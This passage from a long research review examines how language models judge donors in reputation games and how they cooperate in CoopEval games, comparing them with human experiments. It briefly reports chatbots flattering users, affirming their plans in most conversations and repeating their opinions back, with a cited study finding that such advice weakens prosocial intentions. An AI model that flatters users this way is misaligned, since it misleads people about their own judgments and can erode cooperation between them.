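That conclusion is only partly supported, because the range of 0.5 to 0.75 comes from a map of norms that all begin 1, 0, which excludes any leniency about refusing good recipients. The newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models are more lenient about such refusals than the older ones. GPT-4o looks close to simple standing on the map, but Pires and colleagues found that its full norm produces little cooperation because it sometimes approves of refusing good recipients. In a population of discriminators, a rare defector earns 1.07 under GPT-4o's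 norm, compared with 0.25 under Llama 3.3 70B's.

Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash show the same effect. They judge donors to bad recipients similarly, but Gemini is much more lenient about donors who refuse good ones. By the same arithmetic, defectors can invade a population of helpers and discriminators under Gemini's norm once discriminators fall below 28 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under Phi-4's. Pires and colleagues report that cooperation differs strongly between the two models.

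Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro support high levels of cooperation even though they have no consistent rule for bad recipients. The difference between the third and fourth numbers keeps discriminators in the population, and a model can get that difference roughly right without following any named norm. For Grok 2 and GPT-4o, though, the result is sensitive to the stories used. When Pires and colleagues shifted each norm by one standard deviation and recalculated the index, it changed a good deal for these two models but hardly at all for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

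### When people disagree about reputations

All these results assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues, who make the same assumption, call it "a strong idealization". In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) note that models with public reputations and models with private ones can produce vastly different results.

When reputations are private, Ana acts on her own opinion of Ben, but Carla judges Ana by what Carla thinks of Ben. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains how one disagreement can then lead to more.

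The population model handles this by treating the opinions of donor and observer as independent. In a population of discriminators, both think the recipient good with probability r², both think him bad with probability (1 − r)², and each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability r(1 − r). The equation for r becomes

r = r² × P(G,C) + r(1 − r) × [P(B,C) + P(G,D)] + (1 − r)² × P(B,D).

The middle term covers donors who help someone the observer thinks is bad or refuse someone the observer thinks is good. Solving the equation for each norm, again with b = 5 and c = 1, gives these results (our own arithmetic).

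| Norm | Share in good standing | Discriminator earns | Rare helper earns | Rare defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1.49 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| Simple standing | 0.88 | 3.47 | 3.87 | 0.65 |
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 |
| Shunning | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.89 | 0.05 |

Under stern judging, discriminators, helpers and defectors are all in good standing exactly half the time, so reputation no longer indicates how a person behaves. Defectors receive as much help as anyone else without helping others.

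Image scoring does not depend on the recipient's reputation, so its row is the same as before. All the equations reduce to their public versions, and the index for pure image scoring stays at about 0.51.

The ranking reverses because the norms differ in how they reward a discriminator relative to a defector when the observer and the discriminator disagree about the recipient. The discriminator and the defector act differently only when the discriminator thinks the recipient is good and helps. If the observer also thinks the recipient is good, helping earns credit under every norm. If the observer thinks the recipient is bad, helping still earns credit under image scoring. It does under simple standing too, but refusing would have earned the same credit, so the discriminator gains nothing over the defector. Under stern judging, helping counts against the discriminator, while refusing would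 have earned the defector credit. When opinions of recipients are evenly split, agreement and disagreement are equally common, so the discriminator's gains and losses under stern judging cancel out.

Llama 3.3 70B's norm is a softer version of stern judging, so discriminators keep a small lead over a lone defector but lose it quickly as defectors become more common. With public reputations, discriminators earn more than defectors as long as they make up at least 21 per cent of the population. With private reputations, they need to make up about 87 per cent. Pires and colleagues found that this norm produces more cooperation than any other they tested when reputations are public, but nearly none when they are private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, keeps a moderate level of cooperation in both cases.

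Simple standing also does badly. Under this norm, helpers have a clear advantage over discriminators, and once helpers have let defectors spread, recovery is harder. Refusing a bad recipient counts as good, so half of a population of defectors is in good standing, and discriminators waste help on them. Across the whole range of norms, Pires and colleagues found that only those near image scoring sustained any real cooperation when reputations were private. In earlier simulations, too, private opinions undermined norms that work in public. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai reported in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (2017) that cooperation became unstable and worked under fewer norms, although discriminators and unconditional helpers could coexist stably.

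In the population model, gossip moves reputations from fully private towards fully public. Members copy one another's opinions, and after one act of copying per member, 37 per cent of the original disagreement remains. A norm's value therefore depends on how much the people using it share their opinions. People who ask an assistant privately about a colleague, and never discuss the answers with one another, are close to the fully private extreme.

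### Would everyone consult the same model?

Pires and colleagues assume that every observer consults the same language model. Sharing a model can't remove all disagreement, because each observer supplies her own opinion of the recipient in the prompt. If Carla tells the model that Ben is good and Dan tells it that Ben is bad, they can get opposite verdicts on Ana.

A shared adviser could still reduce one kind of disagreement. For a middle value such as 0.685, the private calculation draws each observer's judgment separately. But such values mostly reflect differences between stories, so two people who described the same refusal in the same words would usually get the same answer. This would help little under pure stern judging, because that rule has no middle values and all disagreement under it starts with mistakes.

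People would disagree more if they relied on different models. If two observers agreed that a recipient was bad, and one asked Phi-3.5 Mini to judge a refusal to help while the other asked Llama 3.3 70B to judge the same refusal, they would get opposite verdicts about 80 per cent of the time. Pires and colleagues did not calculate how such mixtures of models would affect cooperation, but they suggest it for future work.

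### Do people adopt a model's verdict?

The population model also assumes that people fully adopt the verdict. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that little research has examined whether people follow language models when judging who helped whom. The closest experiments, on other moral questions, suggest that people often, but far from always, adopt the models' judgments.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing. When ChatGPT gave only its verdict, 77 per cent of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 23 per cent of those advised against. When it also gave reasons, the figures were 70 and 27 per cent, not significantly different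 from those without reasons. Attributing the same advice to a human moral adviser made little difference.

If some participants adopted the verdict and the rest judged as they would have anyway, the gap between the two groups equals the share who adopted it. That share was 54 per cent for the verdict alone and 43 per cent for the verdict with reasons. These estimates are probably too high. The experiment, run in May 2023, counted only the 1,269 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. People may also hold firmer views about a neighbour's stinginess than about an artificial dilemma.

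Even partial adoption might change how a population behaves. Suppose reputations are public, and a share of judgments follows Llama 3.3 70B while the rest follow image scoring. By the test above, discriminators would resist invasion by helpers once the model's share passed about 51 per cent, which is close to the estimates from the trolley experiment. With GPT-4o, they would not resist it even at full adoption. The 51 per cent figure assumes that people start out as image scorers.

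People seem reluctant to give up a judgment once they have made it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people in Japan judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite view. Only about 32 per cent reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37 per cent in the other. Those who had been less confident were more likely to do so. An observer who has no settled view of Ana may therefore be easier to sway than one who has already condemned her.

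The evidence is mixed on whether the reasons given for moral advice matter. Krügel and colleagues found that leaving them out made no difference, but *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. Both findings could hold if people are less likely to adopt advice with a bad justification than advice with none. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's influence was similar to an expert's, though some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were resistant to it. Resentment of someone who refused to help could be one of those emotions.

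### From opinions to action

Even a complete change of opinion would affect cooperation only if people acted on it, as discriminators in the population model always do. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, give some reason to doubt that people would. They told a chatbot to push 53 participants towards harsher or more lenient views of wrongdoing. On a nine-point scale of immorality, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, which are more relevant here because withholding help is a form of punishment, changed less and inconsistently. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift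 anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

An experiment with real money found no clear effect of advice on donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence for no effect was weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible. Giving to a charity also differs from deciding whether a particular person deserves help.

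The same experiment raises a problem for measuring norms with isolated prompts, because the chatbot's advice changed in conversation. Asked directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the chatbot accommodating the user's view. They found that it affirmed the user's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. If the same happens when people ask about others, Carla and Dan might each hear their own opinion of Ana repeated back. People would then be using a norm closer to the one they already had than to the one described by the four numbers Pires and colleagues measured.

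Agreement of this kind can also affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received advice that did not flatter them. The drop was 28 per cent for hypothetical conflicts and 10 per cent in live conversations. The study measured participants' intentions in their own disputes, so the results provide little evidence about judging strangers, but they show that advice can weaken cooperation even when it does not judge a third party.

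### Keeping private opinions aligned

The usual remedies for disagreement, institutions and gossip, require people to share information. *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (Yukari Jessica Tham et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) proposes a simpler one. In its model, observers use each encounter to update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor.

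Kobe University (2026), where Tham works, describes the most effective rule for judging recipients, which the team calls recipient image scoring. Observers judge someone who receives help as good and someone who is refused help as bad. If Carla thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad, and both then see Ana refuse to help him, both now think he is bad. Because they now agree about Ben, their earlier disagreement can't affect how they judge the next person who meets him.

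The team searched more than a million combinations of norms for ones that remain stable and highly cooperative when opinions are private. They found 61, all of which update the recipient's reputation in some form. Tham points out that updating recipients' reputations could also lead to exclusion or bullying, since people would think badly of someone just because others treat him badly. One mistaken refusal to help Ben could turn everyone who saw it against him. Tham says it is still an open question whether people really judge recipients this way.

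This question is also open for language models. Pires and colleagues asked the models only for an opinion of the donor, not whether Ben's reputation should change after Ana refuses him. Adding that question to the same stories would show whether a model's judgments tend to bring private opinions into agreement.

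## How steady are the judgments, and do people judge the same way?

The population model treats each language model's four numbers as a fixed rule, but the verdicts behind those numbers change with the names in the story, the kind of help at stake and even one added sentence of instruction. Human verdicts vary too, though experiments show a fairly regular pattern. People mostly approve of helping anyone, disapprove of refusing to help a good person, and judge refusing to help a bad person as neither good nor bad.

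### Names

Pires and colleagues compared the models' verdicts across stories grouped by the gender the names suggest. Averaged over all 21 models, a woman who refused to help a man got a good label more often than usual, and a man who refused to help a woman got one less often. Verdicts stayed close to the average when donor and recipient had the same gender.

Names from different parts of the world also changed the verdicts, most strongly when the donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. The largest gaps for gender and region were almost 10 per cent, and they appeared mainly when the donor refused. Swapping one name for another can change both gender and region, so the combined effect may be larger.

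Every name appears with the same requests, so differences between the stories can't explain these gaps. But only four names represent each region, so one name's associations may account for part of a regional gap. The gaps are large enough to matter. In a population of discriminators with b = 5 and c = 1, a good reputation is worth 5, so raising the chance of earning one by ten percentage points is worth 0.5, or half the cost of helping.

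### The kind of help

How the request was described affected the models' judgments more than the names did. Models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation when the story named a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits than when it mentioned only unspecified help.

The 40 per cent figure probably means 40 percentage points, because Pires and colleagues' charts plot differences between probabilities. The recipient's reputation makes a difference of about 33 points. Averaged over the 21 published norms, models approve of 10 per cent of refusals to help a good recipient and 42 per cent of refusals to help a bad one. What the recipient asks for may therefore affect the verdict on a refusal as much as the recipient's reputation does. If the 40 per cent is a relative drop, the difference made by the request is nearer 20 points.

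A reasonable observer should ignore names but might well care about the request, since refusing someone a meal seems worse than refusing an unspecified favour. But the population model applies one norm to every encounter. People who consulted these language models would on average use something closer to image scoring when the recipient needs food, and something closer to simple standing when the request is vague.

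The norms of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small changed little when names and requests varied, while those of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B changed a lot. Llama 3.3 70B's norm also produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, so that result depends on one of the least steady norms in the study.

### Missing answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B often gave answers that Pires and colleagues had to discard. Claude typically replied that it had too little information to call anyone good or bad. Phi-4 listed ethical considerations without reaching a verdict. Both models gave such answers mostly when the donor refused to help or the story left out the costs and benefits.

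Llama 2 13B usually gave a verdict but added a long explanation. In one answer it called Wei "bad" for refusing to help Mei, then mentioned the qualities a good person should have. Because the answer contained both "good" and "bad", it counted as invalid. Gemma 2 27B also produced a few garbled or empty replies.

Discarding answers does not bias the average if the missing verdicts would have resembled the rest. Otherwise, the possible error grows with the share missing. If a share m of the answers is missing and the usable ones average a, the average over all stories lies between (1 − m)a, if every missing verdict would have been "bad", and (1 − m)a + m, if every one would have been "good". For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average for refusing a bad recipient is 0.621. If 30 per cent of its answers were missing (an invented figure), the full average could be from 0.43 to 0.73.

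The missing verdicts would probably have differed from the recorded ones. Claude and Phi-4 withheld judgment more often on vague stories, which the average model judges more leniently, so their approval rates for refusals may be too low. Llama 2 13B's rate could be too high, at least when the recipient is good, because an explanation of why a refusal is bad can easily include the word "good".

Claude and Phi are among the families that best support the claim that newer models make more use of reputation, but in both families the newer model has many missing answers. Part of the change between versions could therefore come from a change in which stories are counted.

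### Adding an instruction

Pires and colleagues also tested whether an extra sentence in the prompt could steer a model's norm. They reran the whole set of stories on four models, adding one of these instructions each time:

- **Universalisation** asks the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged the way it does.
- **Empathising** asks it to consider what it would have done in the donor's situation.
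- **Signalling** asks it to consider whether its opinion clearly rewards cooperative behaviour and discourages uncooperative behaviour.
- **Motivation** points out that its opinion can affect whether others help in future, and adds that "our goal is to maximize cooperation".

The table shows the results for bad recipients. Each cell gives the approval rate for helping, then the approval rate for refusing.

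| Model | No instruction | Universalisation | Empathising | Signalling | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.620, 0.699 | 0.466, 0.432 | 0.612, 0.677 | 0.641, 0.297 | 0.869, 0.443 |
| Phi-4 | 1.000, 0.529 | 0.999, 0.470 | 1.000, 0.844 | 1.000, 0.367 | 1.000, 0.482 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.614, 0.013 | 0.006, 0.000 | 0.310, 0.002 | 0.318, 0.000 | 0.828, 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000, 0.206 | 0.999, 0.151 | 1.000, 0.136 | 1.000, 0.153 | 1.000, 0.145 |

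When the recipient was good, Gemini, Phi-4 and Qwen approved of every donor who helped, whatever the instruction, and of very few who refused. Llama 3.1 8B was far less stable. Without an instruction, it approved of helping a good recipient in 84.7 per cent of stories. The rate fell to 76.7 per cent with the motivation instruction, 58.9 with signalling, 42.5 with empathising and 1.8 with universalisation.

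With the universalisation sentence, which asks the model to think about cooperation, Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost every donor bad, regardless of what the donor did or who the recipient was. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping a good recipient benefits the donor only if it raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by more than 0.2. Here it raises that chance by only 0.018, so nobody has a reason to cooperate under this norm.

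Several of the paper's general statements do not match its numbers. Pires and colleagues write that empathising moved Gemini 1.5 Pro towards shunning, though less than it moved Llama. But Gemini's approval rates fell by only 0.008 for helping and 0.022 for refusing. They also write that universalisation made all the models more critical of helping bad recipients, but for Phi-4 and Qwen the change was 0.001.

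The paper also states that all four models stayed in the same region of norms, but only Qwen kept the same nearest named norm throughout. Gemini starts nearest to simple standing, but is nearest to shunning under universalisation and to image scoring under signalling and motivation. Some of the printed averages are also wrong. For signalling, the paper gives the average change in approval of helping a bad recipient as −0.144, but the four models' results average −0.069.

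### Told to maximise cooperation

The clearest result is that motivation moved all four models towards image scoring, though Phi-4 and Qwen moved only slightly. Yet in Pires and colleagues' simulations, image scoring produces much less cooperation than stern judging or simple standing when reputations are public.

They do not report cooperation levels for the altered norms, but the earlier comparison between discriminators and a rare unconditional helper suggests the effect. With b = 5, c = 1 and public reputations, the helper earns more than the discriminators if approval of helping a bad recipient exceeds approval of refusing one by more than about 0.206. Motivation raised that difference in every model. For Gemini, it rose from −0.079 to 0.426, so unconditional helpers could spread among discriminators, which would then allow defectors to spread.

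Phi-4's gap fell below the threshold, from 0.471 to 0.156, only when the model was asked to empathise by imagining itself in the donor's place. This request therefore did more to protect discriminators than asking it to maximise cooperation.

A likely explanation is that each prompt describes a single encounter, in which helping is clearly more cooperative than refusing. The benefit of excusing some refusals appears only over many encounters, when it keeps discriminators from being replaced by people who help defectors. A model would have to infer this benefit from a one-sentence goal.

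Image scoring holds up best when reputations are private, so it is not always a bad answer. None of the four instructions specifies whether people share their opinions, so the model cannot know which norm would serve the goal. Wei and colleagues also found that background information in the prompt shifted verdicts about groups of three.

### Do people look behind a refusal?

Early experiments on people seemed to favour image scoring. *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) found that in seven of the eight groups of Swiss students, recipients who got money had been more generous than those who got none. Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020) repeated the experiment in *Cooperation through image scoring*, and FORRT's atlas of replications records the repeat as successful in its entry *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*. But the result also fits simple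 standing, because generous people usually have good reputations under both norms.

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to distinguish image scoring from simple standing. They formed 23 groups of seven and secretly instructed one member of each group to refuse every request. Both rules predict that others will stop helping this person. Image scorers should then penalise those who refused to help this person, whereas people who follow simple standing should regard the refusal as justified.

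The other players penalised those who refused to give to the uncooperative player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than simple standing predicts. Those who refused also gave more to everyone else, as if to repair their reputations.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* suggests why people might prefer the simpler rule. To decide whether Ana's refusal to help Ben was justified, an observer must know whether Ben deserved help, which depends on whether Ben's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on. One missing encounter can make this impossible to work out. Missing encounters matter less to a running score, since someone with 15 more acts of help than refusals still looks generous if a few are left out.

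Many people looked up the context of a recipient's past decisions when they could do so easily. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In most groups, they could also ask what the recipient had known about the other person when making one of those decisions, for free in some groups and for a small fee in others.

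Most requests for information were about refusals, 62.5 per cent when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost something. Donors tended to help recipients who had refused a selfish person and to turn away those who had refused a helpful one. But the most common strategy was to consider only the recipient's record. Of the players who responded consistently to context, one responded to the context of help and the rest to the context of refusals.

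People's tasks also differed between experiments. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, point out that participants in the 2001 experiment had to play the game while keeping track of everyone else, which may have left them less attention for context. Someone who only reads about an encounter and rates the donor has an easier task, which is also the one Pires and colleagues gave the models.

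### People judging the same four cases

In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people to rate donors in the same four cases that make up a second-order norm. They ran three experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 participants. The first described a restaurant worker asking a colleague to take over a night shift, the second described someone asking a neighbour for personal advice, and the third described a donation game between strangers in which the recipient had donated in all of the last five rounds or in none.

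Participants rated how reliable and likeable the donor was and how much sympathy they felt for him. The three ratings add up to a score from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. These are the median scores implied by Yamamoto and colleagues' regression results.

| Experiment | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Personal advice | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
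| Donation game | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

In all three experiments, the median score for refusing to help a bad recipient was exactly the midpoint. The scores formed a single cluster in the middle, whereas a mixture of people following image scoring and people following simple standing would have produced two clusters. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withheld judgment, but they cannot tell whether participants chose not to judge or didn't know what to think.

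Withholding judgment could still support cooperation. If a neutral verdict leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, as the leading eight require. The human pattern would then match one of those eight norms. Confirming this would require stories that give the donor's previous reputation, which neither Yamamoto and colleagues nor Pires and colleagues included.

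Tateishi and Imada repeated the donation-game version with 604 people in Japan, who rated donors from 0 to 100. Donors who refused to help a bad recipient were again rated close to neutral, while those who refused a good one scored about 16 points lower. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by only about 4 points.

People's judgments also depended on group membership. Tateishi and Imada divided participants into two groups by which of two painters they preferred. When participants judged donors who helped, the recipient's reputation affected their ratings by about 6 points more if the donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group than if both were in the other group.

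The participants' choices did not match their ratings. When asked whether they themselves would donate to each donor, they were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada did not expect this and have no clear explanation for it.

### People and models side by side

No published study seems to have given people and language models the same donation-game stories. *Outraged AI* compares 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults, but on whether they would pay to punish unfairness. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* builds on work on justified defection and tests whether people accept an AI's verdict when they are unsure themselves. Their acceptance depended on what the verdict was and on what another evaluator said.

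The separate studies allow a rough comparison between people and models. People rate helping a bad recipient almost as highly as helping a good one, and most models approve of both. Llama 3.3 70B differs most from people here, because it usually labels a donor bad for helping a bad recipient. The norm that produced the most cooperation in public would therefore probably have seemed strange to these participants.

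Gemma 2 9B's norm, (1.000, 0.033, 0.993, 0.497), looks most like the human pattern of good, bad, good and neutral, and Phi-4's is almost as close. But in the fourth case, a typical participant gave a single refusal a middling score, while the two models had to choose between two words and called about half of the refusals good. Phi-4's answers were not counted when it declined to choose, although declining may have been closest to what people do.

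The stories also differed. Yamamoto and colleagues told participants what the recipient had done, such as taking time off from night shifts for selfish reasons, while Pires and colleagues told the models only that they had thought badly of the recipient. A direct test would give people and models the same stories and scale, including a neutral option.

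## Do language models act on reputation when they decide whether to help?

Helping a player, unlike judging one, means giving something up. When language models decide whether to help, they respond to a partner's reputation, though less strongly than to how the partner has treated them. In one set of experiments, six models cooperated 77 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner, but about 40 per cent when partners changed and they had to rely on each partner's record.

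### Early results with GPT-4

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted laboratory experiments on people to test GPT-4 and asked it to reason step by step before choosing. They looked for two kinds of indirect reciprocity. Upstream reciprocity means passing help on, as when Ben helps Ana and Ana then helps Carla. Downstream reciprocity means helping others to earn a reputation that will bring help later. GPT-4 showed both, but only the downstream kind depends on reputation, because in the upstream kind Ana helps Carla regardless of how Carla has behaved before.

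GPT-4 was less inclined than people to reward cooperative acts, and it retaliated strongly against uncooperative ones. In a later version of the paper, Leng and Yuan tested eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models, and most showed patterns consistent with direct and indirect reciprocity. Models whose written reasoning mentioned fairness or altruism were more likely to act generously, and those whose reasoning mentioned self-interest were less likely to.

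### The CoopEval games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the older GPT-4o and four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximise its own points in four games.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players choose at the same time. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. This is a donation game played in both directions at once, with b = 2, c = 1 and an extra point for each player.
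- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns without knowing the first player's choice. Investing and sharing give each player 10 points. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner gets 20. If the first player doesn't invest, they get 4 each, or 6 and 2 if the second player shares anyway.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it. Undercutting pays until both players name 2.
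- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps a point or contributes it. Contributions are multiplied by R = 1.5 and shared equally, so a contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

The models played each game once, without any extra rules, and then under several arrangements meant to encourage cooperation. Under Repetition, they kept the same partners. Under two reputation conditions, they met random partners each round. In all three conditions, the models were told that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and they could see the previous three rounds. The experiment actually ran for 15 rounds, with later rounds counting for less in the final score.

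### What a partner's record looks like

In the simpler reputation condition, Reputation−, the prompt lists the partner's recent encounters and what each player did. It might show that Ana refused to cooperate with Ben, but not whether Ben's earlier behavior justified her refusal. Reputation+ can reveal justified defection because it adds what Ben had done to others before that, what those others had done earlier, and so on within the three-round window.

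Neither condition labels anyone good or bad. The record consists of entries such as "Agent #9 (played A0, received 0pts)". The model has to work out from the payoffs that A0 is the cooperative action. This is harder than the task Pires and colleagues gave their observers, who were told whether the recipient was good or bad.

The reputation conditions also do not completely exclude direct reciprocity, because random partners can meet again. In Tewolde and colleagues' sample prompt, the model is about to play the same agent as in the previous round.

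### How much the models cooperated

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs, which can be converted into cooperation rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it adds 1 to their total. An average payoff of 1.407 means that players cooperated 40.7 per cent of the time. Similar arithmetic gives the share of players who contributed in the public goods game and the share of first players who invested in the trust game. For the traveller's dilemma, the table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. All figures are percentages.

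| Game | Played once | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Trust game | 9 | 89 | 67 | 43 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 33 | 17 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 |

The newer models almost always defected when they played only once, with or without reasoning. Most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about one time in five.

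Reputation raised cooperation in three of the four games, but always by much less than repeated play did. Two other arrangements worked better than either. Letting players delegate their choice to a mediator recovered about 70 per cent of the possible gain, and letting them agree on payments for particular actions recovered 80 per cent.

In the public goods game, a model sees two partners' records at once and cannot withhold its contribution from only one of them. Under the reputation conditions, every model except the two Gemini versions kept its point in the first round at least half the time. Under Reputation+, the Gemini versions averaged 0.95 and 0.99 points, less than the 1 point they would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.15, so some players still profited at the expense of others even when records were available.

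### Why reputation helped less than repetition

Theory does not predict this gap. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation under either Repetition or Reputation+ if the game is likely enough to continue. Their proof for Reputation+ uses a strict version of standing, in which a player who defects against a good partner becomes permanently bad, but defecting against a bad partner does not harm the player's reputation. Universal defection is also stable under both, so whether players cooperate depends on what they expect of one another.

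Suppose that players look only at what a partner did in the last round. Cooperating costs 1 now. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, it pays only if

0.8 × 2 × (h_C − h_D) > 1,

where h_C is the rate at which others cooperate with someone who has just cooperated, and h_D is the rate for someone who has just defected. The difference must exceed 62.5 percentage points. A single partner who plays tit for tat makes it 100 points, so two such players can sustain cooperation whatever the rest of the population does. When partners change, the average player has to distinguish this sharply between cooperators and defectors. A few models that defect against everyone, or cooperate with everyone, reduce the incentive for all the others.

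The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, leaving out the Gemini version that gave no reasons. Under the reputation conditions, 58 per cent of decisions cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, which is unusually high. Reciprocity, the intention to reward or punish a partner's behaviour, appeared occasionally under Repetition but not under reputation. The models seem to have used a partner's record mainly to predict what the partner would do, rather than to judge what the partner deserved.

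The models' responses rarely showed confusion about the rules, but this is only weak evidence of understanding, since a model can misread a record without any sign of it in the response. The stated reasons may also be rationalisations.

Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt for comparison, and its results suggest that changing partners is not enough to prevent cooperation. In this game, cooperating is the best choice if the partner also cooperates, so there is no temptation to exploit a cooperator. Models averaged 4.96 points out of 5 under Reputation− and 4.79 under Repetition. They had difficulty with changing partners only in games where defection was tempting.

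### Does a longer record make things worse?

Reputation+ produced less cooperation than Reputation− in all four main games, although it provides the information needed to recognise justified defection. The differences in the trust and public goods games are several times the reported margins of error, but those in the prisoner's dilemma and traveller's dilemma are small enough to be due to chance.

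Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation averaged 44 per cent under both Reputation− and Reputation+ across the five settings they tried. Each had the higher cooperation rate in two settings, and they were almost equal in the fifth. The extra history in Reputation+ therefore had no consistent effect in the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to the donation game.

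Where Reputation+ did harm, its layout may be partly responsible, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. It nests each player's history inside the histories of those who met that player, so the same encounter can appear repeatedly. The sample prompt uses 14 entries to describe six encounters. Agent 10 defected once, in round 8, then cooperated twice, but the defection appears four times. Without the nested histories, the same layout would have six entries and show the defection once. A model that counts entries without checking for duplicates would judge Agent 10 too harshly.

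The experiment never presented the same history without duplicates or replaced it with a one-word label, so its results cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of its presentation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that people may also favour simpler records, citing the experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which players mostly ignored the reasons for a refusal.

### A good record and no record

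Under the reputation conditions, a bad record clearly counted against a player. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. A good record seemed to hurt too, since models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

This does not show that cooperating damaged anyone's reputation. All players start together, so partners without a history appear only in the first round. In later rounds, a model may have lost points to a defector. Its own record may include a defection, which gives it reason to expect the next partner to defect. The partner who cooperated last time may also have defected in one of the two earlier rounds the model can see. Any of these could reduce cooperation, even if the partner's latest act counted in its favour.

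Under Reputation−, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54 to 41 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Higher cooperation in the first round could also explain this fall. The scores weight each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first round makes up 30 per cent of the score when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, 21 per cent when it is 80 per cent and roughly a tenth when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation dropped after the first round, the score would fall as the chance of another round rose, even if the models ignored that chance. Under Reputation+, there was no steady trend.

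### When the reputation is stated outright

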